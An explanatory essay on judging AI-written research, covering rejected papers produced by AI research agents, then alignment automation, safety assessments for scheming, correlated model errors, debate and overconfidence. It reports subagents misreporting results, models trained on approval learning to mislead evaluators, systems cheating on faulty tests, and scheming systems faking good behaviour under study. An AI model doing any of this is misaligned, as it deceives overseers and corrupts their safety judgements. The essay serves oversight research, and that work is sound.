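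The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for GPUs, its own computer and open access to the web. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below the acceptance standard. People intervened twice more, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

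The authors then filled in a NeurIPS review form:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, objected that its five traits seemed hand-picked. He also thought its main measure might be circular. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then scored them by how many words typical of that trait they used. A model could do well by picking up vocabulary alone.

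Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, found a worse reasoning error. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. As far as he could tell, the alarm it recommended instead was an existing method or part of one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

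The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this didn't happen. The review of the code and logs found no significant reward hacking. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each mistake. Africa also found one result interesting: training a model on the *style* of harmful answers did not lead it to give harmful ones.

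### Five recurring failures

The logs explain how competent engineering led to two rejected papers. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures, which overlap somewhat.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had hand-picked or generated artificially, and presented the negative results as substantive findings. A negative result is very weak evidence against an effect if the experiment was too small to detect it.

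Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents were uncreative when an experiment failed, and rarely designed a stronger test or looked at the question in another way. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

Backtracking was the third problem. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours refining a paper about why the task couldn't be done. The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours because an early test looked good.

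The agents also made poor use of their resources. They could check their spending and the time, yet one used just over a third of its API budget and the other about 40%. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours because they learn how long research takes from what humans have written.

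Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit. The main text of the Personas paper had no graphs of results, while the original authors' paper had 15 figures.

These failures would be hard to detect with the earlier checks, because the numbers were real, the code ran, and a single script reproduced the results. The agents in the Anthropic study did much better, but they had a score to raise and could see after every attempt whether it had gone up. Here the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

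### What the agents did with criticism

Each agent could ask a subagent for a review based only on the finished PDF and a review form, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

When told in a review that the evidence didn't support a claim, the agents narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of collecting better evidence. After enough rounds of review, the papers were honest but so heavily hedged that Africa had trouble finding out what the agent had done. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

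The AI reviews contained most of what the human graders later said. The last review of the Personas paper questioned the word-counting measure and objected that the traits were hand-picked. The last review of the TabPFN paper pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that none could succeed. But the reviews listed these objections among many small ones, and the agents gave them all much the same weight, while the human graders put the fatal objections first.

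Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case their verdicts could help train better researchers. They add that two bad papers can't show this, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. To find out, someone would have to give the same reviewers good papers from the same field.

### The repeat with a second model

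A poor result might be due to the software around a model rather than the model itself, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's own agent software. If the agent stopped early, a program sent it a new review of its paper and told it to continue.

This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a large test or for writing. Its draft had no novel contribution, badly formatted figures and no appendices. It did find and use a real dataset whose distribution changes, which the Opus agent had done only in its last experiments. Both published author reviews cover the Opus runs, so the evidence on the second model comes from the research team's reading of its work.

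Two earlier trial runs, in which Opus 4.8 did not use extended reasoning, had failed in similar ways and produced worse papers. The team then asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software to address those failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, which was similar to what the agents had done in their research.

### How much two gradings can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If agents succeeded at such tasks half the time, they would still fail both one time in four. By the usual 5% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above 78%. The reviews and logs are more informative than the count, since neither paper came close to acceptance and the same faults appeared in all five runs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that agents may do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

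The graders' possible bias is a more serious concern. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They are also coauthors of the study, whose core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. Africa's notes contain a sign of such bias. In an aside he said he would leave out of a review, he complained that the agent's paper misses the point of his own.

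Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have published the reviews and most of the other materials so that outside experts can check. The logs and paper from one run remain private because the human paper is still unpublished. I think the objections themselves are a better answer to the charge of bias.

The circular measure and the inference from a few failures that something is impossible are faults regardless of which approach a grader prefers. AI reviewers that had never seen the human papers pointed out both.

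Using other graders would remove the conflict of interest but create new problems. Kirgis and colleagues mention a project in the natural sciences in which outside experts compared AI papers with published studies. Those graders had no paper of their own to defend, but the agents could have seen the published answers in training or found them online.

The study also lacks a human comparison, because nobody gave a human team the same question and six days to work on it. The original authors had months and used far more computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the graders complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good reply to the claim that the agents needed more time, but it doesn't show how a skilled newcomer to the question would have done in a week.

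The task may also have pushed the agents towards weak papers, because they had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth publishing. The models are no longer the newest. Anthropic deliberately limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test it as a researcher. The team plans further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### When to pay for expert grading

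Detailed grading takes days of a specialist's time, so it makes sense only for papers that have passed the cheaper checks and that somebody intends to rely on. Let r be the share of such papers that are still flawed, m the experts' miss rate, L the hours that people would waste by relying on a flawed paper, and C the hours that grading takes. Ignoring sound papers that the experts wrongly reject, grading saves time if

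**r(1 − m)L > C**

If grading a paper takes 16 hours, 5% of papers are flawed and the expert misses a fifth of those, grading saves time on average only when relying on a flawed paper would waste more than 400 hours. It is therefore worthwhile for a lab about to spend six months building on a result, but not for someone who wants to cite it in passing. If 40% of papers are flawed, which may be closer to the truth for open-ended work by agents, the threshold falls to 50 hours.

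Experts can also grade a sample of papers to estimate the quality of a whole batch. The sample has to be random, because experts who grade only the best ten of 200 papers learn little about the other 190. Even a random sample leaves a lot of doubt if it is small. If all ten papers in a random sample are sound, up to 26% of a large batch could still be flawed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take a random sample of 59 papers, all of them sound.

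More graders per paper reduce the effect of personal opinion. By the NeurIPS estimates, shared quality accounts for half of the variation in one reviewer's score, so it should account for three quarters of the variation in the average of three scores. The average scores from the two committees should then have had a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would make them seem to agree more than they did. Graders should therefore write down their scores before they discuss a paper.

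### What to ask the graders

An overall score is the least useful thing a grader can provide. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the separate qualities of a paper, and the shadow evaluations show why. The Personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality and 1 for clarity, which tells its reader much more than "reject". Some questions are particularly useful for AI-generated work:

- Does the paper answer the question it was given, or an easier one?
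- Which single fault does the most damage, and what experiment would fix it?
- Were the data and measures chosen for a good reason, or because they were convenient?
- What is new here, and which earlier work comes closest?
- Which result, if any, would you use in your own research?

The second question addresses the weakness of the AI reviews, which found the important faults but didn't rank them. The last question helps rescue work, such as the finding about harmful style, from a rejected paper.

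Graders need the code and logs as well as the manuscript, or they will miss faults like the overlapping data in the workshop paper. They should also state any stake they have in the question. Where possible, organisers should mix in human-written papers of known quality without labelling them. If the graders reject the good ones too, the standard is too high or the graders are biased against a particular approach.

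### Reporting every attempt

Developers who claim that a system can do research should publish how many ideas it generated, how many it pursued, how many runs it started and finished, how many papers went to which venues, and what happened to each. They should also say who made each selection and what people changed. Yamada and colleagues come close to this standard, but they say only that they ran each idea several times. With the exact number of runs, a reader could work out how many manuscripts the system wrote for each one that passed.

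Developers should fix the number of submissions in advance. A developer who keeps submitting until a paper is accepted will always have an acceptance to report, and the number of rejections before it will depend on luck. Developers should also count pilot runs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose theirs, including the two whose papers they considered too poor to send to the graders.

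## Judging research that no test can settle

Experts are poor at recognising right answers on hard-to-supervise tasks, so their grades on those tasks are unreliable. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, a company could rely on a wrong conclusion and release a dangerous system before later work exposed the mistake.

AI companies still plan to automate this research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the companies expect human safety researchers to fall behind once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team would trust more than itself to do it well. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten measurable failures, still call measuring the success of alignment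 research "enormously challenging".

### What a safety assessment has to establish

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It has to find a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 1% of the systems given a 1% risk do scheme. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

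The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second case people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong:

1. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings.
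2. Somebody then has to judge what the proxies imply about the real system, and how much confidence many such results add up to. Both are hard-to-supervise tasks.
3. Agents that learn from human verdicts on these tasks will learn the errors in the verdicts. Human reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they make the same errors.
4. Even if every study is right within its stated uncertainty, people or agents can combine the studies wrongly.
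5. In other fields, repeated work would expose the error. Here the company may deploy the system first.

The second step is the most debatable. The argument works only if experts are confidently wrong about what a proxy implies. If they were merely uncertain, an honest assessment would be vague and wouldn't persuade a careful company to deploy anything. The support for such confident error comes from the history of science, including the long belief in the aether, not from measurements of how well people judge alignment research.

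### Why the errors may be harder to spot

People doing alignment research by hand face the same five steps. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to find, and the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the judges. This tends to remove the errors that judges notice and leave the ones they don't. Suppose that among 100 papers, 20 have an obvious error and five have a subtle one, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They miss two obvious errors and four subtle ones, or 24% of the total. If training removes all the obvious errors, reviewers miss four of the remaining five, so their miss rate rises to 80%, but only four flawed papers get through instead of six. Such training leaves readers worse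 off only if it also creates new, persuasive errors, or if readers become too trusting because they rarely find errors.

There is some evidence that training on an imperfect reward creates persuasive errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared this with training on a reward that tracked the correct answers. The imperfect reward raised human approval much more, but it also led evaluators to accept more wrong answers. The models had apparently learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses. These were older models answering questions and writing short programs, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in research today.

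The volume of research is another reason. Agents produce more work, so it contains more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure miss more of them. The backlog of unreviewed mathematics from October shows that reviewers are under pressure. The claim that a larger body of evidence also hides more complicated dependencies between studies is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model under test could see the name. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this may not think to check for it. So far this is mostly conjecture. The experts in the shadow evaluations found familiar mistakes, such as testing an idea on hand-picked data, but those are also the mistakes experts are best at finding.

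The idea that future alignment solutions will rest on arguments people can't follow is pure conjecture, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Mathematicians already struggle to read some AI-generated proofs. Lean can check many of those proofs, but no equivalent exists for safety assessments.

The remaining reason, that AI-generated studies are more likely to be wrong together, has the most evidence behind it and the largest effect on an assessment.

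### Ten studies that share one assumption

Suppose that ten studies all report that a new system is safe, and that each study has a 10% chance of giving this result for a system that is scheming. If the studies mislead independently, the probability that all ten do so is

**0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001**

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that they all rest on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that every study misleads if it is. The probability that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Each study taken alone is exactly as reliable as before.

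To see what this does to a safety assessment, take an assessor who starts with a 20% probability that the system is scheming, and assume that all ten studies would clear a system that really is safe. If the assessor treats the studies as independent, the probability falls to about one in 40 billion. If they share the assumption, it falls only to

**(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%**

A single study would have brought the probability of scheming down to 2.4%, so the other nine only halve it. A hundred more studies of the same kind would barely change it. Varying the assumptions helps much more. If five of the ten studies rested on one assumption and the other five on an unrelated one, each with a 5% chance of being false, the probability would fall to about 0.06%.

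Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory that treats an AI assistant as a character selected by training. Studies can also depend on the same measure. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, every study that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

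Safety engineers map known dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. The networks can't include a dependency that nobody has noticed. An assessor could instead ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to track, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement in choosing them.

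Several tests show that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

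Averaging several models' answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, pooling 15 models did not reduce their bias, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model were all wrong about a teammate between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

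Using models from different developers should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models that share a developer or base architecture make more similar errors. This may help less as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

All of these tests use questions with known answers, and none measures how often AI-generated studies share a hidden false assumption. Human researchers can share false assumptions too, because they have teachers, methods and fashions in common. The forecasting result suggests that models do this more, but forecasting is very different from designing a study.

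### Starting with work that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In his essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he aims for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Judging their work should be easier than judging the work of a superintelligence, and these systems could then help with the harder problems.

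Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a textbook on string theory by working through the physics, or by finding out who wrote it and how they checked it. Most people do some of both. There is usually good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but this evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so its output needs closer checking.

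Researchers can gather evidence about an AI system's process in two main ways. They can study its behaviour, for instance by training it on easy problems and testing whether it stays honest and competent on harder ones whose answers they know. They can also examine its internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Good results give them some reason to trust the system on questions where they can't check the output. A scheming system could fake good behaviour during the experiments, so researchers need to rule out scheming before they rely on this evidence.

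How well people can judge the output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improved | Reducing a measured rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes formal methods | Studying how a trained behaviour carries over to new settings |
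| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Building an overall safety case |

He thinks humans have a fairly strong record on normal science and a much weaker one on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy and futurism. He therefore proposes automating the experimental work first. Large numbers of AI researchers could then test methods for judging outputs and processes, and people could use the methods that worked to judge conceptual research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the technical account of Anthropic's automated researchers, similarly treats benchmarked failures as a comparatively safe place to start.

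Commercial pressure may help too. Companies that want to automate biology and other sciences will face many of the same evaluation problems and have a strong incentive to solve them. But they may not need to solve them completely, since a drug company whose AI picks the wrong molecule can usually try again.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk. They disagree about how much of the earlier work avoids this difficulty. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build AI systems as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that seemingly well-defined tasks involve many judgement calls. For example, an agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which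 behaviours to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

An experiment can test a proposed idea, but it can't show that nobody has overlooked a better explanation. Starting with experimental work still seems right, since the judgement calls in it at least leave data that others can reanalyse, but this gives much less assurance about the final step.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

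When a question is too hard to judge as a whole, people may be able to judge its parts. This is one form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't evaluate unaided. Splitting a question works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, the judges get them right, and someone knows how to combine the answers.

All three conditions held reasonably well for the modular proof checker of Barkallah and colleagues, which beat a model that read the whole proof at once. Logic determines how the steps of a proof fit together, but a safety assessment would include questions that logic doesn't settle, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Carlsmith doubts that a big team of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely someone divided the work. Experts might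 have the same difficulty with research far beyond their own level.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest theoretical result on splitting claims. One AI debater defends a claim by splitting it into smaller ones, and a second picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it.

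Suppose the field has 99 papers and the first debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If the second debater checks ten of the 66 at random, the chance of finding a wrongly counted paper is about 96%. If the first debater had named only 50 supporting papers, a single wrongly counted paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and ten checks would find it only 20% of the time. Under the rules, a debater who relies on an argument this fragile loses.

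This rule addresses a problem in earlier versions of debate, where a dishonest debater could build an argument whose flaw the opponent had no efficient way to find. The work required still grows with the number of levels. If the second debater has a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each of three levels, one run of the debate has a one-in-64 chance of exposing the lie, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance. That is far less work than checking every claim at the bottom level, which would have about 970,000 claims if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

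The proof assumes that the final human judge is correct. If all 66 papers rest on a false assumption that the judge also believes, random checks will not reveal the error. The majority vote also counts each paper separately, however much the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods, which had no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. The new rule protects against a few bad parts in a large argument, but not against a mistake they all share.

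### Letting models argue

In a simpler form of debate, one model gives an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that the judge will find flaws more easily when the critic is trying to point them out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

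Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models under the main instructions, and made no significant difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the method takes less compute than a full debate.

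Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to verify the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked much less themselves once they had the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Because there were only five pairs, these conditions are no more than a reasonable hypothesis.

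Earlier trials of debate had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues write that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, but less when the judge could see everything. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that debate did best among four kinds of oversight contest, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

The experiment used tasks with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. On such tasks, a critic can offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check it. In a dispute over whether a test of honesty measures honesty, the critic may have no evidence that the judge can check as easily. Elasky and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their result carries over to fuzzy tasks.

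### Training on tasks that have answers

The third remedy is to train agents on tasks people can check, and to rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. The two tasks seem related, since both require understanding why models lie.

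It is hard to tell whether the skill has carried over to the second task, because if people could measure performance on that task, they could train on it directly. Bowkis and colleagues add that if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned about the tests and perhaps little about honesty.

The evidence is mixed. The training methods that Anthropic's agents devised carried over to held-out tests, but only to tests of the same kinds of failure. Bad habits can also carry over. Li and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which systems that learned to cheat in faulty programming exercises went on to behave dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming. Training on checkable tasks is therefore risky if some of the checks are faulty, and many coding benchmarks have proved to be faulty.

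Neither result tests the transfer that matters here. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would come closer, using stand-ins for hard-to-supervise tasks. One stand-in is a finished research project whose outcome the researchers know, but which is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Another is a task that only specialists can judge. Non-specialists would supervise the agent using the method under test, and specialists would mark the result. In a third experiment, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with help from agents, would try to find them. This would give a miss rate for a whole body of research, but only for errors that the first team knew how to make.

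### Acting on a result that nobody can check

Until such experiments succeed, a reader deciding what to do with a persuasive paper can ask how persuasive it would have been if its conclusion were false. If a model trained on human approval would have written something equally convincing either way, the paper's persuasiveness is no reason to believe it. Evidence is useful to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the conclusion were false.

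*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) turns this into a rule for accepting a model's answer. The decision depends only on checks that the answer has passed, each of which has a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. The rule sensibly ignores the model's advocacy, since in experiments where a single adviser argued for an answer, many of the judges' errors arose when the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A paper on an unsettled question will contain some claims that have no such check. The reader can list these separately as assumptions and state how likely each is to be false.

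The next step is to group the supporting studies by the assumptions they share and count each group as roughly one piece of evidence. A critique from a different developer's model may reveal an assumption the researchers missed, provided somebody checks its objections. If an agent chose the studies, the reader should also look at some that it left out.

How sure the reader needs to be depends on what happens if the paper is wrong. In Kuhle's model, where a correct result is worth V and an incorrect one does damage D, trusting a paper without further checking makes sense only if its probability of being wrong is below

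**V / (V + D)**

If the next step is an experiment, and a mistake would waste twice as much as a success would gain, the reader can accept a risk of up to 33%. If the next step is to deploy a system, and a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, the limit is 1%. The ten studies with a shared assumption left a risk of 1.2%, so they would justify the experiment but not the deployment, even though treating them as independent would put the risk at one in 40 billion. Adding an eleventh study of the same kind wouldn't justify deployment, but adding one good study that doesn't depend on the assumption probably would.

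## Whether errors become rarer as systems become more capable

How much checking future research will need depends on whether more capable systems make fewer errors. Error rates can fall on a fixed set of tasks, on whatever tasks people give the systems at the time, or in the work people accept after checking it. People who rely on published research care mostly about errors in accepted work, which can become more common even as systems fail less often on a fixed set of tasks.

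### Fewer flawed papers, more of them accepted

In the first example of a check, 300 of 1,000 papers were flawed, the check missed 10% of those, and 4.3% of the accepted papers were flawed. Suppose a newer system writes only 100 flawed papers per 1,000, but the flaws are harder to see and the same check misses 60% of them. It accepts 60 flawed papers and 855 sound ones. The generation error rate, e, has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, but the residual error rate has risen to

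**60 / (60 + 855) ≈ 6.6%**

The odds that an accepted paper is flawed are e/(1 − e) multiplied by m/a, where e is the share of submitted papers that are flawed, m is the miss rate (the share of flawed papers that are accepted), and a is the share of sound papers that are accepted. The improvement in the system divides e/(1 − e) by about 3.9. If a stays the same, an accepted paper is more likely to be flawed than before only if m grows by more than that factor, which in this example means rising above about 39%.

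A system can't make readers worse off just by dropping its obvious errors. Of the older system's 300 flawed papers, 30 got past the check. If the newer system only stopped making 200 of the errors that the check used to catch, 30 flawed papers would still get through. The miss rate would triple to 30%, but the residual error rate would fall to 3.4%. For 60 flawed papers to get through, something else would have to change. The system might make persuasive errors that it didn't make before, people might give it harder problems, or reviewers might become careless because they so rarely find anything wrong.

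### The case for expecting fewer errors

The simplest argument is that slop comes from weak systems. The commenter who told Demski that a sloppy AI is just one that doesn't work very well also argued that developers can't build much more powerful systems without making them better at understanding unfamiliar subjects, and that this improvement would get rid of the slop. On this view, nobody needs to work on slop separately.

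The commenter also said the worry seemed inconsistent. If a system's ideas for making AI safe sound good but don't work, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail in the same way, and the system wouldn't get far enough to be dangerous.

Some errors have disappeared as models improved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets 1.

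The Anthropic agents' results on held-out tests suggest that training against a verifier also works, at least when the verifier is sound. Developers have a reason to extend this training to other work, since customers will presumably pay more for correct answers.

That last argument depends on customers noticing errors. A company will complain the same day if its AI writes a program that crashes, but it may not find out for years if the AI misreads the research literature.

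### The case for expecting errors that are harder to find

Demski replied to the commenter that people can quickly test whether a proposed change makes an AI system more powerful, but not what the change leads to in the long run. A system could therefore be good at speeding up AI development while giving bad advice about its long-run effects.

Demski watched a developer try a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from one prompt. The first few simple examples seemed like magic. Over the next few hours the developer grew less excited and concluded that the tool had been tuned for the sort of example people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress users for days, then weeks, without solving the underlying problem.

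One view is that a system does very well on familiar work and on anything with good feedback, but its performance drops suddenly just beyond that. On this view, people who have only seen the system do well assume that it will do as well on other work.

Demski calls his argument conjectural. Both sides expect errors to become rare where feedback is fast, but they disagree about whether systems will get better at unfamiliar problems before people start relying on them for such problems.

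There is some evidence that training on approval makes models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy before this stage but matched it much less well afterward.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured overconfidence in four families of small open models with released versions from several stages of training. He defined it as the average probability a model assigned to its chosen answer, minus the share of answers it got right. Overconfidence rose by 9.3 percentage points after the stage that trains a model on preferred answers. Moon compared existing versions rather than running the training himself, so other differences between the stages may have contributed. He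 also cites earlier work in which a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities fixed most of the problem, so the probabilities may still help separate right answers from wrong ones even when they are inaccurate.

Overconfidence removes one of the signs a reader might use to find errors, though it doesn't show that the errors are harder to see. It also fits the previous section's argument that approval training leaves in place the mistakes reviewers miss.

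Skill on tasks that a program can check may also not carry over to other tasks. Models write well even though no program can mark an essay, which optimists can cite as evidence that skill does carry over. Bowkis and colleagues think writing is the wrong comparison for research. People can usually recognise good writing, so their feedback on it is a much more reliable training signal than their feedback on what a set of experiments implies.

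A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives an example of how such an error could survive ordinary checking. He looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found estimates of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. He thinks the shorter one measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. If so, repeating the experiment would produce the same number without revealing that it had been misinterpreted.

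Asking a model to look for mistakes like this is only partly effective. A reader can usually check an omission the model identifies, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing.

### Failure on longer tasks

People give better systems harder work, so the error rate on the tasks they assign may not fall. Time horizons, a measure developed by the research organisation METR, help illustrate this. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its 80% time horizon is the length it completes in 80% of attempts.

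Both numbers describe a lot of failure. A system working at its 80% horizon still fails one task in five. If success falls along the usual S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, the chance of failing a task of length T is

**Tᵏ / (Tᵏ + Hᵏ)**

where H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steep the curve is. Take an invented system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, which makes k about 0.86. The table compares it with a successor whose horizons are both twice as long.

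| Length of task | Failures, first system | Failures, successor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 12% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 77% | 64% |

The successor does better in every row. But the chance of failure depends only on the ratio of T to H, so if people respond by assigning tasks twice as long, those tasks will fail as often as before.

A system with a long horizon can still be unreliable. The curve implies that the first system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than three minutes. This estimate lies well beyond the two points used to fit the curve, so the true length could be quite different, but it would be far shorter than 10 hours.

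A time horizon doesn't measure whether failures are easy to notice. When a program won't run, its user can see that it failed and loses an afternoon, but a wrong analysis that looks finished may go into a paper.

### How cheating changes the score

Cheating makes success rates harder to interpret because an evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks of 10 hours each. It completes 50 honestly, fails 30, and passes the tests on the other 20 by exploiting a fault in them. The evaluator can count the cheating as failure, leave those runs out or accept them as passes:

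| Treatment of the 20 runs | Success rate | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 62.5% | 18 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 27 hours |

The last column uses the same curve as before. The system did the same work in each row, but the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. A system that cheats more often could therefore seem to be improving faster than it is.

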